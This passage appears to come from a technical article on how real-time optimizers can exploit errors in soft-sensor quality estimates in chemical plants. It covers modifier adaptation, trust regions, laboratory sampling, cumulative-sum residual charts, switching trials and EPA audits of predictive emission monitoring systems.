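| 1 bar | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.6 points |
| 2 bar | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.2 points |
| 3 bar | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.8 points |

An engineer who checks only whether the corrected estimate matches the latest laboratory value would see a perfect match after every update. However, as Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) explain in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, adding a constant to the quantity being minimized does not change where its minimum lies.

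A bias update is more useful when quality is a limit rather than the score. Suppose the optimizer saves steam while keeping the estimated impurity at or below 2.0%. It raises the pressure by 1 bar and cuts steam by two tonnes per hour, which leaves the estimate at 2.0% but raises the true impurity to 2.6%. After the bias update, the estimate is also 2.6%. The optimizer could restore the steam, but it raises the pressure by another bar instead, because that brings the estimate back to 2.0% without using more steam. It restores the steam only when the pressure reaches its limit, so the product stays off specification until then. Restoring the steam returns the true impurity to 2.0%.

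So the bias update eventually corrects the impurity, but it leaves the column at maximum pressure for no benefit. The optimizer can make this mistake because it has two ways to adjust one estimate. *Model Accuracy for Economic Optimizing Controllers* (Forbes and Marlin, 1994) studied bias updates in plants like this, which have different numbers of manipulated and controlled variables.

### Correcting the slope

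Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2009), in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization*, correct both the level and the slope of the model. They tested their method, modifier adaptation, on a real system of three tanks. Applied to a soft sensor at the current operating point u_k, it gives

corrected estimate = ŷ(u) + ε + λ(u − u_k),

where ε is the true quality minus the estimate at u_k, and λ is the true slope minus the estimator's slope. The term ε is an ordinary bias update. The term λ changes which moves look like improvements.

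In the distillation example, the estimate falls by 0.6 points per bar while the true impurity does not change, so λ is 0 − (−0.6), or +0.6 points per bar, which cancels the false gain from pressure. For steam, both slopes are −0.3 points per tonne, so λ is zero. The optimizer now adds two tonnes of steam per hour, and the true impurity falls to 1.4%.

With the correction, the estimator satisfies Ghadrdan and colleagues' condition, H G_x = G_y, at the current operating point. Their method builds the right response into the estimator in advance, whereas modifier adaptation measures it on the plant and repeats the measurement after each move.

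If the procedure settles at an operating point, that point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the real plant, meaning that, based on the measured slopes, no small permitted change would improve the result. This holds even if the model is wrong elsewhere or has the wrong structure. However, the guarantee requires exact slopes, and the procedure may not settle.

When the optimizer is minimizing, the corrected model must also curve upwards at the true optimum in every direction that the limits leave open. In *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor developed checks for whether a model's optimum can coincide with the plant's, and applied them to two simplified models of the same reactor.

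The earlier reactor example, with its peak at 70 °C, shows what can happen without curvature, because the ReLU network continues in a straight line above 60 °C. Suppose the optimizer may choose any temperature from 40 to 100 °C and starts at 60 °C, where the network's slope is correct. With no limit on the move, it goes to 100 °C. The true slope there is −1.2 points per degree, and correcting the network to match it moves the highest estimate to 40 °C. The network's original slope is correct there, so the correction disappears and the optimizer returns to 100 °C. It alternates between the two temperatures indefinitely, with a yield of 62% at both.

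Combining the slope correction with a trust region ends the cycle. With a radius of 8 °C, the optimizer first moves to 68 °C and keeps the move, which raises the yield by 1.9 points instead of the predicted 3.2. It then proposes 76 °C, which is past the peak. After five rejected moves, it accepts 70.6 °C. Marchetti and colleagues' 2016 review restates an earlier theorem that this combination brings the plant's slope to zero under certain conditions. But the first move achieves almost all of the improvement, and the move to 70.6 °C adds only 0.07 points, which a laboratory might not be able to detect.

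### The cost of measuring slopes

The simplest way to measure slopes is to change one manipulated variable at a time. Each set of slopes then takes one baseline measurement plus one per variable. At one sample per eight-hour shift, a set takes a day for two variables and more than four days for twelve, and the optimizer needs a new set after each move.

Laboratory error makes small changes hard to use. If each laboratory value has a random error of 0.1 points, a slope estimated from a 0.1 bar change in pressure has a standard error of 1.4 points per bar, more than twice the true correction of 0.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.14 would take 100 samples at each of the two pressures, or about 67 days at one sample per shift. A change of 1 bar achieves the same precision with one sample at each pressure.

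Large changes also introduce error, because they measure the average slope over a curve. In the reactor example, the true slope at 60 °C is 0.4 points per degree, but comparing the yields at 60 and 70 °C gives 0.2. Large changes can also take the plant outside its limits.

A common way to reduce the effect of noise is to apply only part of each new correction. On a test problem with two variables, del Rio Chanona and colleagues ran modifier adaptation 30 times with different random noise, and applied 80%, 50% or 20% of each correction. With 80%, the optimizer approached the optimum quickly but then scattered widely around it; applying 20% reduced the scatter but took much longer.

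Another approach is to measure slopes in only a few directions. Marchetti and colleagues' 2016 review reports that this worked for a power-generating kite, whose flight path would otherwise have required measuring many slopes. The final result is optimal only in the chosen directions, so if a team using a soft sensor left out pressure, the false gain from pressure would remain.

The optimizer's own moves can provide some of the slopes without extra tests, but only if the moves differ enough. If every move raised steam and pressure together, the measurements would not show their separate effects. In his doctoral thesis, Marchetti (2009) derived an upper bound on the slope error and used it to restrict the next operating point, so that the optimizer's moves also provide the data needed to estimate the slopes.

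Imperfect slope estimates can still be useful. In an experiment reported in *Economic MPC with modifier adaptation*, a predictive controller with modifiers earned about 20% more profit than the same controller without them, and 130% more when the process had constraints, despite estimation errors. These percentages depend heavily on the starting profit, so the 130% gain may not be larger in money than the 20% gain.

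### Gaussian process versions

del Rio Chanona and colleagues avoid separate slope measurements by fitting Gaussian processes to the differences between a physical model and the plant's measured results. The corrected model is the physical model plus the fitted difference, and every measurement improves both its level and its slopes.

Their optimizer can also reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it. When minimizing cost, it can subtract βσ from the estimate, which makes uncertain operating points look better. This would be dangerous if the optimizer relied on the estimate alone, but a measurement follows every move and the radius limits the possible loss. The reward made runs on the small test problem much more likely to reach the optimum. Without it, some runs stopped at a poor operating point, probably because of noise.

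They then tested the method on the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard benchmark. The simulated plant has three reactions, but the optimizer's model has only two and omits an intermediate substance. The optimizer sets one feed flow and the reactor temperature, with limits on leftover raw material and a by-product. In 30 runs with different noise, it always came close to the optimum within 7 to 11 moves, though it broke the limits several times along the way. Older forms of modifier adaptation performed comparably. At one sample per shift, 11 moves would take nearly four days, not counting the initial samples.

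A simulated photobioreactor was more demanding. It uses cyanobacteria to make phycocyanin, a blue pigment, and the optimizer chooses the light and nitrate feed for each of six stages, twelve variables in all. Starting from an imperfect physical model, all eight runs came close to the optimum within 25 to 40 batches. Each batch lasts 240 hours, so a single reactor would need 8 to 13 months, plus about four months for the 13 initial batches. Measuring slopes one variable at a time would take 13 batches for each new set, so the Gaussian process search used about as many batches as two or three sets of slopes.

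The physical model had a large effect. Without it, some runs reached the optimum after 20 batches, but others were still far from it after 50. Where records are sparse, a soft sensor built only from records helps the optimizer less than a physical model does.

Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, tested the trust region together with a safety margin on the same photobioreactor. They required each limit to hold with a probability of at least 90%. They used a margin of three standard deviations to allow for any error distribution with the stated mean and variance. For normal errors, 1.28 would be enough.

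Without the trust region, the optimizer reached high scores early but broke the limits often and by large amounts. The Gaussian processes were overconfident far from their data, and some of the high scores were possible only because the plant was outside its limits. With the trust region but no margin, violations also increased, and progress slowed because the optimizer had to reverse so many moves. Using both gave the fewest violations. A penalty or margin based on σ is therefore more reliable if a trust region keeps the optimizer close to points with measured results.

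Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues (2025), in *A Trust-Region Framework for Optimization Using Hermite Kernel Surrogate Models*, define the trust region by a bound on the model's error instead of by distance, so the optimizer can go further in directions where this bound is smaller. They prove that the method converges, but the bound depends on a property of the true function that generally can't be calculated. In their experiments they substitute the fitted model's value, which could make the region too large if the model is smoother than the true function. The method also needs the true function's slopes.

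In the Gaussian process simulations, the optimizer received direct but noisy measurements of the results after every move. These simulations show how well confirmation can work when measurements arrive as fast as the optimizer moves, but none of them includes a soft sensor.

### Retraining on the points the optimizer tried

The laboratory values collected after each move can also improve the soft sensor, because they come from conditions that the optimizer moves the process toward and that the original records often lack. If pressure is an input, a single laboratory value at 1 bar above normal can sharply reduce the uncertainty in the pressure coefficient, as the reinforcement learning example showed.

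Retraining helps little if pressure is not an input. Suppose the estimator uses only temperature and was trained on 1,100 records whose temperatures had a standard deviation of 1 °C. After the pressure move, the team adds the new record, in which the tray is 3 °C warmer and the impurity is 2.0%. Refitting raises the estimate at that temperature by only about 0.005 points, so the pressure move still appears to gain almost 0.6 points.

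Giving the new record much more weight would not solve the problem. Impurity is 1.4% when that temperature is reached with steam and 2.0% when it is reached with pressure, so a formula that uses only temperature can at best return a value in between. It would then underestimate the benefit of steam and still overestimate that of pressure. When laboratory values repeatedly differ from an estimator's output at similar readings, the team should look for a missing input before refitting.

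Rejected moves are especially valuable for retraining because they show where the estimator was wrong. Routine cleaning of industrial data could remove them, since they are few and look like outliers. A team should therefore mark the optimizer's test moves in the plant's records and exempt them from automatic cleaning.

Old data points may also need to be discarded. del Rio Chanona and colleagues keep all past points by default, but they discuss keeping only the most recent ones or only those nearest to the next operating point. Keeping recent points suits a plant whose optimum moves, while keeping nearby points helps locate a fixed optimum.

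Adding measured slopes to the training data can also help. Bian and Xie trained their networks to match both values and approximate slopes, and about 70% of the networks' proposed steps then passed the test against the true function, compared with about 15% without the slopes. A soft sensor usually learns from quality values alone, so it may fit them well and still give the optimizer a poor direction.

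### Choosing which samples to measure

A laboratory with limited capacity has to choose which samples to measure. *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods and Novel Algorithmic Framework for Dynamic Sampling* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to decide when a chip factory should measure a wafer. The model starts from very few measurements and updates itself as new ones arrive. The factory then measures when process control requires it rather than at fixed intervals.

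A Gaussian process makes such planning easy because, once its settings are fixed, σ does not depend on the measured results. The software can therefore calculate how much a proposed measurement would reduce σ before anyone takes it. A second sample close to an existing one would usually add little information.

Sampling by uncertainty fails where σ is too small. For example, if a Gaussian process uses only temperature and has many records of a warm tray, its σ would still be small after the pressure move, so this rule would not trigger a sample.

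A plant should therefore also take samples regardless of σ. Measuring after every set-point change tests the optimizer's predictions directly. Operating points with large predicted gains should come first, because an error there most affects the next move. A few samples at random times would also show how large the error is in ordinary operation, including conditions where the model's predicted uncertainty is low.

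### Laboratory noise, delays and fast policies

Small steps limit the harm from a bad move, but they are harder to verify. Suppose each laboratory value has a normally distributed random error of 0.1 points, and the laboratory takes one sample before each move and one after. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision when the operators keep every move with ρ of at least 0.2. A genuine move achieves the full predicted gain.

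| Pressure move | Predicted gain | Chance of keeping a useless move | Chance of rejecting a genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bar | 0.60 points | 20% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 bar | 0.30 points | 34% | 4% |
| 0.25 bar | 0.15 points | 42% | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of keeping the useless 1 bar move to about 2%. For a 0.25 bar move, the chance is still about 30%, so the team would need more samples. The radius should therefore not shrink below the smallest step whose predicted gain the laboratory can detect. A very small radius would also prevent the optimizer from following an optimum that moves with the feedstock or the condition of the equipment.

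Delays can be a greater obstacle than noise. *Run-to-Run Control Utilizing Virtual Metrology in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Baseman, He and colleagues, 2016), an IBM patent, reports that measurements of plasma-etched wafers can take up to three days to arrive. With a three-day delay, an optimizer that waited for each result could make only about ten confirmed moves a month. If it kept moving, each result would describe earlier settings, and the software would have to match the result to the settings in use when the wafer was processed.

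The patent combines real and virtual measurements according to their errors. In one of its models, the last measured wafer gets less weight as more unmeasured wafers follow it, because the process may have drifted. If an optimizer is changing the settings, the weight should also fall as they move away from the measured settings, since a measurement from an hour ago may be of little use for a new recipe.

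A reinforcement learning policy cannot wait for a laboratory result after each move. If it acts every ten seconds, it makes 2,880 moves in an eight-hour shift, and the team cannot tell from a single laboratory value which of them were useful. The team can instead treat a change of policy as one move. It keeps the new policy fixed for a month, compares the average of about 90 laboratory values with the previous month's, and restores the old policy if the improvement is much smaller than predicted. The radius is then a limit on how much the new policy's actions may differ from the old policy's in the same state.

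With an error of 0.1 points per sample, the difference between the two monthly averages would have a standard error of only 0.015 points. Changes in feedstock between the months could easily shift the averages by more than that, so the comparison needs suitable controls. Monthly comparisons also allow only about a dozen policy changes a year. If training continued on the soft sensor's estimates in the meantime, the policy could begin to exploit a new estimator error within hours.

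A plant can avoid this conflict by separating the two tasks. A slow optimizer chooses targets for temperature and pressure and confirms each change with laboratory measurements, while the fast policy is rewarded only for holding those targets. Ordinary instruments measure temperature and pressure directly, so the policy's reward contains no soft sensor estimate to exploit. However, the policy would not respond if product quality changed while temperature and pressure stayed on target, and the plant would not discover the change until the next laboratory measurement.

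## Testing whether a reported improvement is real

Few plants can take a laboratory measurement to confirm every change an optimizer makes. More often, the optimizer runs for weeks, the soft sensor's quality estimates improve, and an engineer then has to work out how much of the improvement is real.

### Signs in the plant's records

The clearest sign of exploitation is an estimate that improves while the laboratory values stay the same. Laboratory values normally improve somewhat less than the estimate because of the winner's curse, so the engineer should compare the sizes of the two changes. If the estimated impurity has fallen by 0.6 percentage points and the average laboratory value by 0.2, about two thirds of the reported gain is not real.

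The residual is the estimate minus the laboratory value for the same moment, so it equals the estimator error apart from the laboratory's own error. When an optimizer exploits the estimator, the residual drifts in the favourable direction as optimization proceeds, which for impurity is downwards. Fouling or a new feedstock can also make the residual drift, sometimes in the same direction, so the engineer can check whether it follows the optimizer's moves. In the distillation example, the residual falls by 0.6 points for each bar of extra pressure and recovers when the pressure returns to normal, whereas a drift caused by fouling would remain.

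A gain that appears only under unusual combinations of inputs is also suspicious. The engineer can calculate how far each hour's readings are from the records made before the optimizer started, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, and check whether most of the estimated gain comes from the most distant hours. But a successful optimizer also takes the plant to new conditions, so this pattern is mainly useful for deciding where to take more samples. The pattern is absent when the estimator is wrong in familiar conditions, as with the steam coefficient that had the wrong sign.

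### A cumulative-sum chart of residuals

If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a single residual of −0.1 means little, but a long run of them is strong evidence of a shift. A cumulative-sum chart adds them up. For an impurity with residual r, the engineer calculates after each sample

C = max(0, previous C − r − k)

and investigates when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. A common choice is half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h. If the residuals are independent and normal and average zero, this gives a false alarm about once in 930 samples, or every ten months at one sample per eight-hour shift. If their average shifts by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about ten samples. Waiting for a single residual beyond three standard deviations would take about 44.

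Suppose k is 0.05 and h is 0.5, and the optimizer raises the column pressure by 0.05 bar each shift. Each increase lowers the estimated impurity by 0.03 points, while the true impurity stays at 2.0%.

| Sample | Estimate | Laboratory value | Residual | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97% | 2.09% | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.94% | 1.88% | +0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.91% | 2.07% | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.88% | 1.96% | −0.08 | 0.14 |
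| 5 | 1.85% | 2.12% | −0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1.82% | 1.87% | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1.79% | 2.04% | −0.25 | 0.56 |

The seventh sample triggers the alarm, a little over two days after the first pressure increase. By then the estimate has fallen by 0.21 points, but no single residual has reached three standard deviations.

The chart has to use the estimate before any bias update. If the control system fully corrects the estimate after each sample, the next residual contains only the error added since then, which averages −0.03 and is smaller than the allowance. With the same seven samples, C would never exceed 0.18. The total correction would still show the drift, so engineers who no longer have the uncorrected estimates can plot that instead. Retraining can also hide a drift, so a team that retrains should keep an unchanged copy of the original soft sensor and chart its residuals too.

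If the soft sensor already had a constant offset before the optimizer started, the engineer should subtract it from every residual. Successive residuals are often correlated, which causes more false alarms and requires a higher limit. If the plant always samples at the start of a shift, the chart cannot show an error that occurs only later in the shift. Sampling at random times avoids this.

### Evidence that neither the optimizer nor the retraining has used

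Once a team has used a laboratory value to correct or retrain the soft sensor, close agreement with that value is no longer good evidence that the sensor is accurate. A plant can therefore withhold a random share of samples, say one in five, from the bias update, the retraining and the optimizer's score. At one sample per shift, this gives 18 withheld values a month. If single values vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their monthly average has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so it can reveal only a large false gain.

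Withheld samples lose their independence if the team uses them to choose between policies. If ten equally good policies each have their own 18 withheld values, the best of the ten averages looks better than that policy's true performance by about 0.18 points. The team then needs new samples to measure the policy it chose.

Laboratory values also contain errors. In Chemical Processing's *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (2006), Oktay Karagoz, a process control engineer at the plastics producer SABIC-Polyolefine in Germany, describes laboratory analyses as more prone to bias than the soft sensor's values. He attributes about 95% of the trouble to the laboratory side, including how staff transfer and analyse samples, and residue left in sample ports after a change of product grade. He attributes the rest to the gas chromatograph. If an optimizer changes grades more often, the residue could make the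 laboratory value differ from a correct estimate. Laboratory tests also miss harm to any property that nobody measures.

Mass balances can test a reported improvement with evidence from other instruments. Suppose a column produces 50 tonnes of bottom product per hour, and the estimated impurity falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. If the improvement is real and the flows are unchanged, an extra 0.3 tonnes of the impurity per hour must leave with the top product. An analysis of the top product could confirm this, but a flow meter with a 1% error on a 50-tonne stream would be off by 0.5 tonnes, which is more than the effect itself. A constant meter error cancels when engineers compare two periods, but a change in the feed does not. If the feed is 100 tonnes per hour and its impurity content rises by 0.3 percentage points, the top product gains the same 0.3 tonnes per hour even if the bottom product has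 not improved.

In *Reliable Emission monitoring with WS.PEMS*, Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen (2026) measured how large an error has to be before it can be detected using balances. They work for Weel & Sandvig, which sells emission monitoring, and tested the company's model of a 25-megawatt gas turbine on real operating data. Their software adjusts 14 measurements as little as possible to make them fit the turbine's mass, energy and pressure relations. It then sums the squared adjustments, each divided by the instrument's variance, and reports a fault if the total exceeds 12.59. At a healthy operating point, the total was 8.54.

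They then added artificial errors to one measurement at a time. The test detected errors in the compressor's outlet pressure once they reached about two standard deviations, but errors in fuel flow only once they reached about eleven. The fuel meter's standard deviation was 0.040 kg/s on a flow of 1.502 kg/s, so the reading could be off by nearly 30% before the test detected the error. Fuel flow also has the largest influence on the calculated emissions.

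Even a very sensitive balance of this kind would not detect most exploitation, because it checks the instruments rather than the soft sensor. A balance can test the soft sensor's estimate only if it includes the quality variable, as the calculation for the two column products does.

A second estimator can be more sensitive if it uses different instruments. On the distillation column, it might use a density meter on the cooled bottom product, since the density of a liquid hardly changes with the column's pressure. After the pressure increase, only the temperature-based estimate would fall. However, both estimators were probably trained on the same laboratory values and would share any bias in them, and a new component in the feed could make both wrong. The optimizer's score must also exclude the second estimate. If the score uses the average of the two estimates, the optimizer will favour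 conditions where that average is wrong.

The plant's owner cares directly about yield in the next process step, off-specification product and customer returns. Chemical Processing reports that Politeno, a Brazilian polyethylene producer, cut off-specification production during grade changes by 40% after installing soft sensors, which gave it 4,000 to 5,000 more tonnes to sell each year. Soft sensor errors can make estimated quality look better more easily than they can increase tonnes sold, at least if customers keep accepting the product. But these results arrive late, have many causes, and can fail to show that nothing improved. If customers accept up to 2.5% impurity, they will return nothing whether the true value is 2.0% or 1.4%. Storage tanks also mix good and bad hours of production before anyone downstream uses the material.

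### A switching trial

Much of the plant evidence for optimizers, such as Evonik's 6% steam saving, comes from before-and-after comparisons, which can't separate the optimizer's effect from other changes between the two periods. In a switching trial, the plant switches between the old and new ways of operating in random order, and the laboratory measures quality under both.

One practical design divides the trial into pairs of shifts. A coin toss decides whether the old or the new policy runs first in each pair, so neither always runs at night or on the older catalyst. The operators let the plant settle after each switch and take the sample near the end of the shift. Ideally, the laboratory staff don't know which policy was running when the sample was taken. The new policy must not change during the trial, and the control system should not carry bias updates from one policy to the other.

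The number of samples per arm, meaning for each of the two operations, is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²,

where σ is the total standard deviation of a laboratory value and δ is the true change that the team wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. With σ = 0.5 percentage points, a change of 0.6 takes about 11 independent samples per arm, and a change of 0.3 takes about 44. At one sample per shift, the two trials last about a week and about a month. Because the team usually has to estimate σ from the same data, it should add one or two samples per arm.

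The formula assumes that samples are independent. On a real plant, a dirty batch of feed or a hot day can affect several samples in a row. If the correlation between successive samples is φ and fades by the same factor with each further sample, a long run under one operation needs about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times as many samples:

| Correlation between successive samples | Per arm, to detect 0.6 points | Per arm, to detect 0.3 points |
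|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 131 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 392 |

With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a change of 0.3 would take 262 samples in total, or almost three months. Sampling more often helps less than it seems to, because samples taken closer together are more strongly correlated.

Switching frequently between the two operations reduces the number of samples needed. If the two operations run in neighbouring shifts, the same batch of feed affects both samples, and much of its effect cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. With a correlation of 0.5, about 22 pairs are enough to detect a change of 0.3, which is 44 samples instead of 262. This works only if the plant settles within a shift. If impurities build up in a recycle stream for days, each sample still partly reflects the previous operation, and the trial understates the difference. The team then needs longer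 periods under each operation and has to accept more correlated samples. The trial will probably not detect harm that takes months to appear, such as faster fouling.

The same samples can reveal exploitation sooner than they can confirm an improvement. Real variation in quality affects both the estimate and the laboratory value, so part of it cancels in the residual, which is the difference between the two. If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 7 samples per arm can detect a 0.3-point shift. A team could therefore learn within a week that at least part of a reported gain is false, although it would need a month to measure the real gain.

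The team should also fix the number of samples in advance. If it checks ten times during the trial and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist rises from 5% to about 19%.

### When the soft sensor replaces the samples

All of these tests except the instrument balances depend at least partly on laboratory values, but many plants install soft sensors partly to reduce laboratory work. Karagoz told Chemical Processing that soft sensors had cut the number of samples he needed by 75%, and Politeno needed five fewer analysts. In the same article, a product manager at the software vendor Pavilion Technologies said that the share of its customers' soft sensors that were part of a control loop, rather than only making predictions, had risen from 20% to 80% in ten years. Reduced sampling and automatic control based on the estimates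 therefore spread in the same period.

If a plant that samples every shift cuts its sampling by 75%, it gets one laboratory value every 32 hours. The switching trial with 44 samples per arm would then take almost four months instead of one. In the chart example, ignoring random errors, the alarm would come after 12 shifts instead of 7, and by then the false improvement would have grown to 0.36 points instead of 0.21.

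A long record of close agreement between samples and estimates doesn't show how accurate the estimates are now if it comes from before the optimizer took over. Managers can still easily use that record to justify cutting samples, because it makes them look redundant. The cut also saves money immediately, while a hidden error costs money later, perhaps from another department's budget.

The figures from SABIC and Politeno are about twenty years old, and there seems to be little public data on how far plants have reduced sampling since. Lawrence and colleagues still gave one sample per shift or per day as the norm in 2024, but they did not report separately on plants where an optimizer acts on the estimate, which need the samples most. Such a plant could still save laboratory work by dropping some routine samples during steady operation, as long as it keeps random samples and those taken after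 set point changes.

### Emission monitoring under EPA rules

Some US plants must by law keep checking a soft sensor. A predictive emission monitoring system calculates the pollution in a chimney from process readings such as fuel flow and temperature, and it can replace a gas analyser if the regulator agrees. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Performance Specification 16* (2017) sets the tests for these systems when plants use them to show that they comply with certain federal air pollution standards.

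Before a plant can rely on the system, testers compare its predictions with direct measurements at low, medium and high load. This takes at least 27 test runs if the plant uses the system to demonstrate continuous compliance, or 9 if it only reports excess emissions. The result is the relative accuracy, which is the average difference plus an allowance for random variation, divided by the average measured value. After certification, the rule requires three kinds of regular check:

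| Check | How often | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor evaluation | Daily | Look for faulty readings among the model's inputs |
| Accuracy audit | In quarters without the yearly test | Compare predictions with at least three 30-minute direct measurements |
| Relative accuracy test | Yearly | Compare predictions with direct measurements in at least nine runs at the normal operating level |

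Above 100 parts per million (ppm), both the audit and the yearly test allow a difference of 10%. At 50 ppm they allow 20%, and below 10 ppm they allow 2 ppm. A plant that passes its first year of audits and the next yearly test may replace the quarterly audits with one mid-year audit until it fails a check. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, still contains these requirements.

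The plant must also define a minimum and maximum for each input, called the operating envelope, and notify operators when a reading goes outside it. Predictions made outside the envelope do not count as evidence of compliance. If development data do not support the stated limits, the plant may use only the range that occurred during the certification test. The plant must repeat the certification after changes that could significantly alter emissions, such as new operating modes.

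According to EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), which introduced the rule, three industry commenters wanted to remove the quarterly audits, and one argued that predictive systems are inherently reliable. EPA kept the audits, replying that it knew of no data showing that the systems' accuracy lasts. However, it rejected a longer accuracy evaluation, like the one for emissions trading, because the cost would make predictive systems impractical. EPA also expected some plants to choose these systems in order to optimize their processes for emissions control, so it had some reason to anticipate optimizers that act on the predicted emission.

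The audits would detect a large and lasting false reduction. Suppose a turbine emits 120 ppm of nitrogen oxides, and an optimizer lowers the prediction to 90 ppm without changing the true emission. Exploiting the model's errors doesn't affect the direct measurement, so at the next audit the prediction is 25% below the measured value and the system fails. But the plant may have reported the false figure for up to three months, or about six under the reduced schedule.

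A smaller false reduction could pass. If the prediction falls to 112 ppm, the difference is about 7%, which is within the limit for the quarterly audit. The system would also pass the yearly test, unless the differences between the nine runs had a standard deviation above about 5 ppm. If the legal limit were 115 ppm, the plant would report compliance while exceeding it. The tolerance is even wider for cleaner plants. At a true emission of 8 ppm, a prediction of 6 ppm would pass, even though the 25% reduction is entirely false.

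Each quarterly audit's three half-hour measurements also cover only 1.5 of the nearly 2,200 hours in the quarter, and the rule does not require random timing. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2016) confirm that the quarterly audit need not cover several load levels. If an optimizer exploits the model only at low load, an audit at high load would not reveal it.

The other safeguards have familiar weaknesses. The daily check tests only for faulty instruments, and the envelope only sets a range for each of the model's own inputs. The envelope does give plants a good reason to keep the optimizer within those limits, because they lose valid data when it exceeds them. The recertification requirement could address part of the problem if the plant and the regulator treat a new optimizer as a new operating mode, but the rule does not mention optimizers.

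Accuracy can also decline without an optimizer. *Long-term Evaluation of Machine Learning Based Methods for Air Emission Monitoring* (Si, Wiens and Du, 2025) evaluates six models of nitrogen oxide emissions over 28 months. Gradient boosting and a neural network had the lowest errors in training, 0.23 and 0.26 kg per hour, but the highest in use, 0.51 and 0.57. Adaptive boosting, a simpler method, had the lowest error in use, 0.48. Si and colleagues attribute some of the inaccurate predictions to drifting sensors and to inputs outside the ranges that were common in the training data. An envelope based on minimum and maximum values would still accept many of those inputs, because a value can be rare in the training data and still be within its limits.

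A plant could test whether an optimizer has lowered emissions by adding a switching trial to the required audits. The plant would run the turbine with and without the optimizer in random order and compare the directly measured emissions. The existing rule requires only that predictions be close enough to measured emissions, so a plant can pass every audit without showing that its emissions have fallen.
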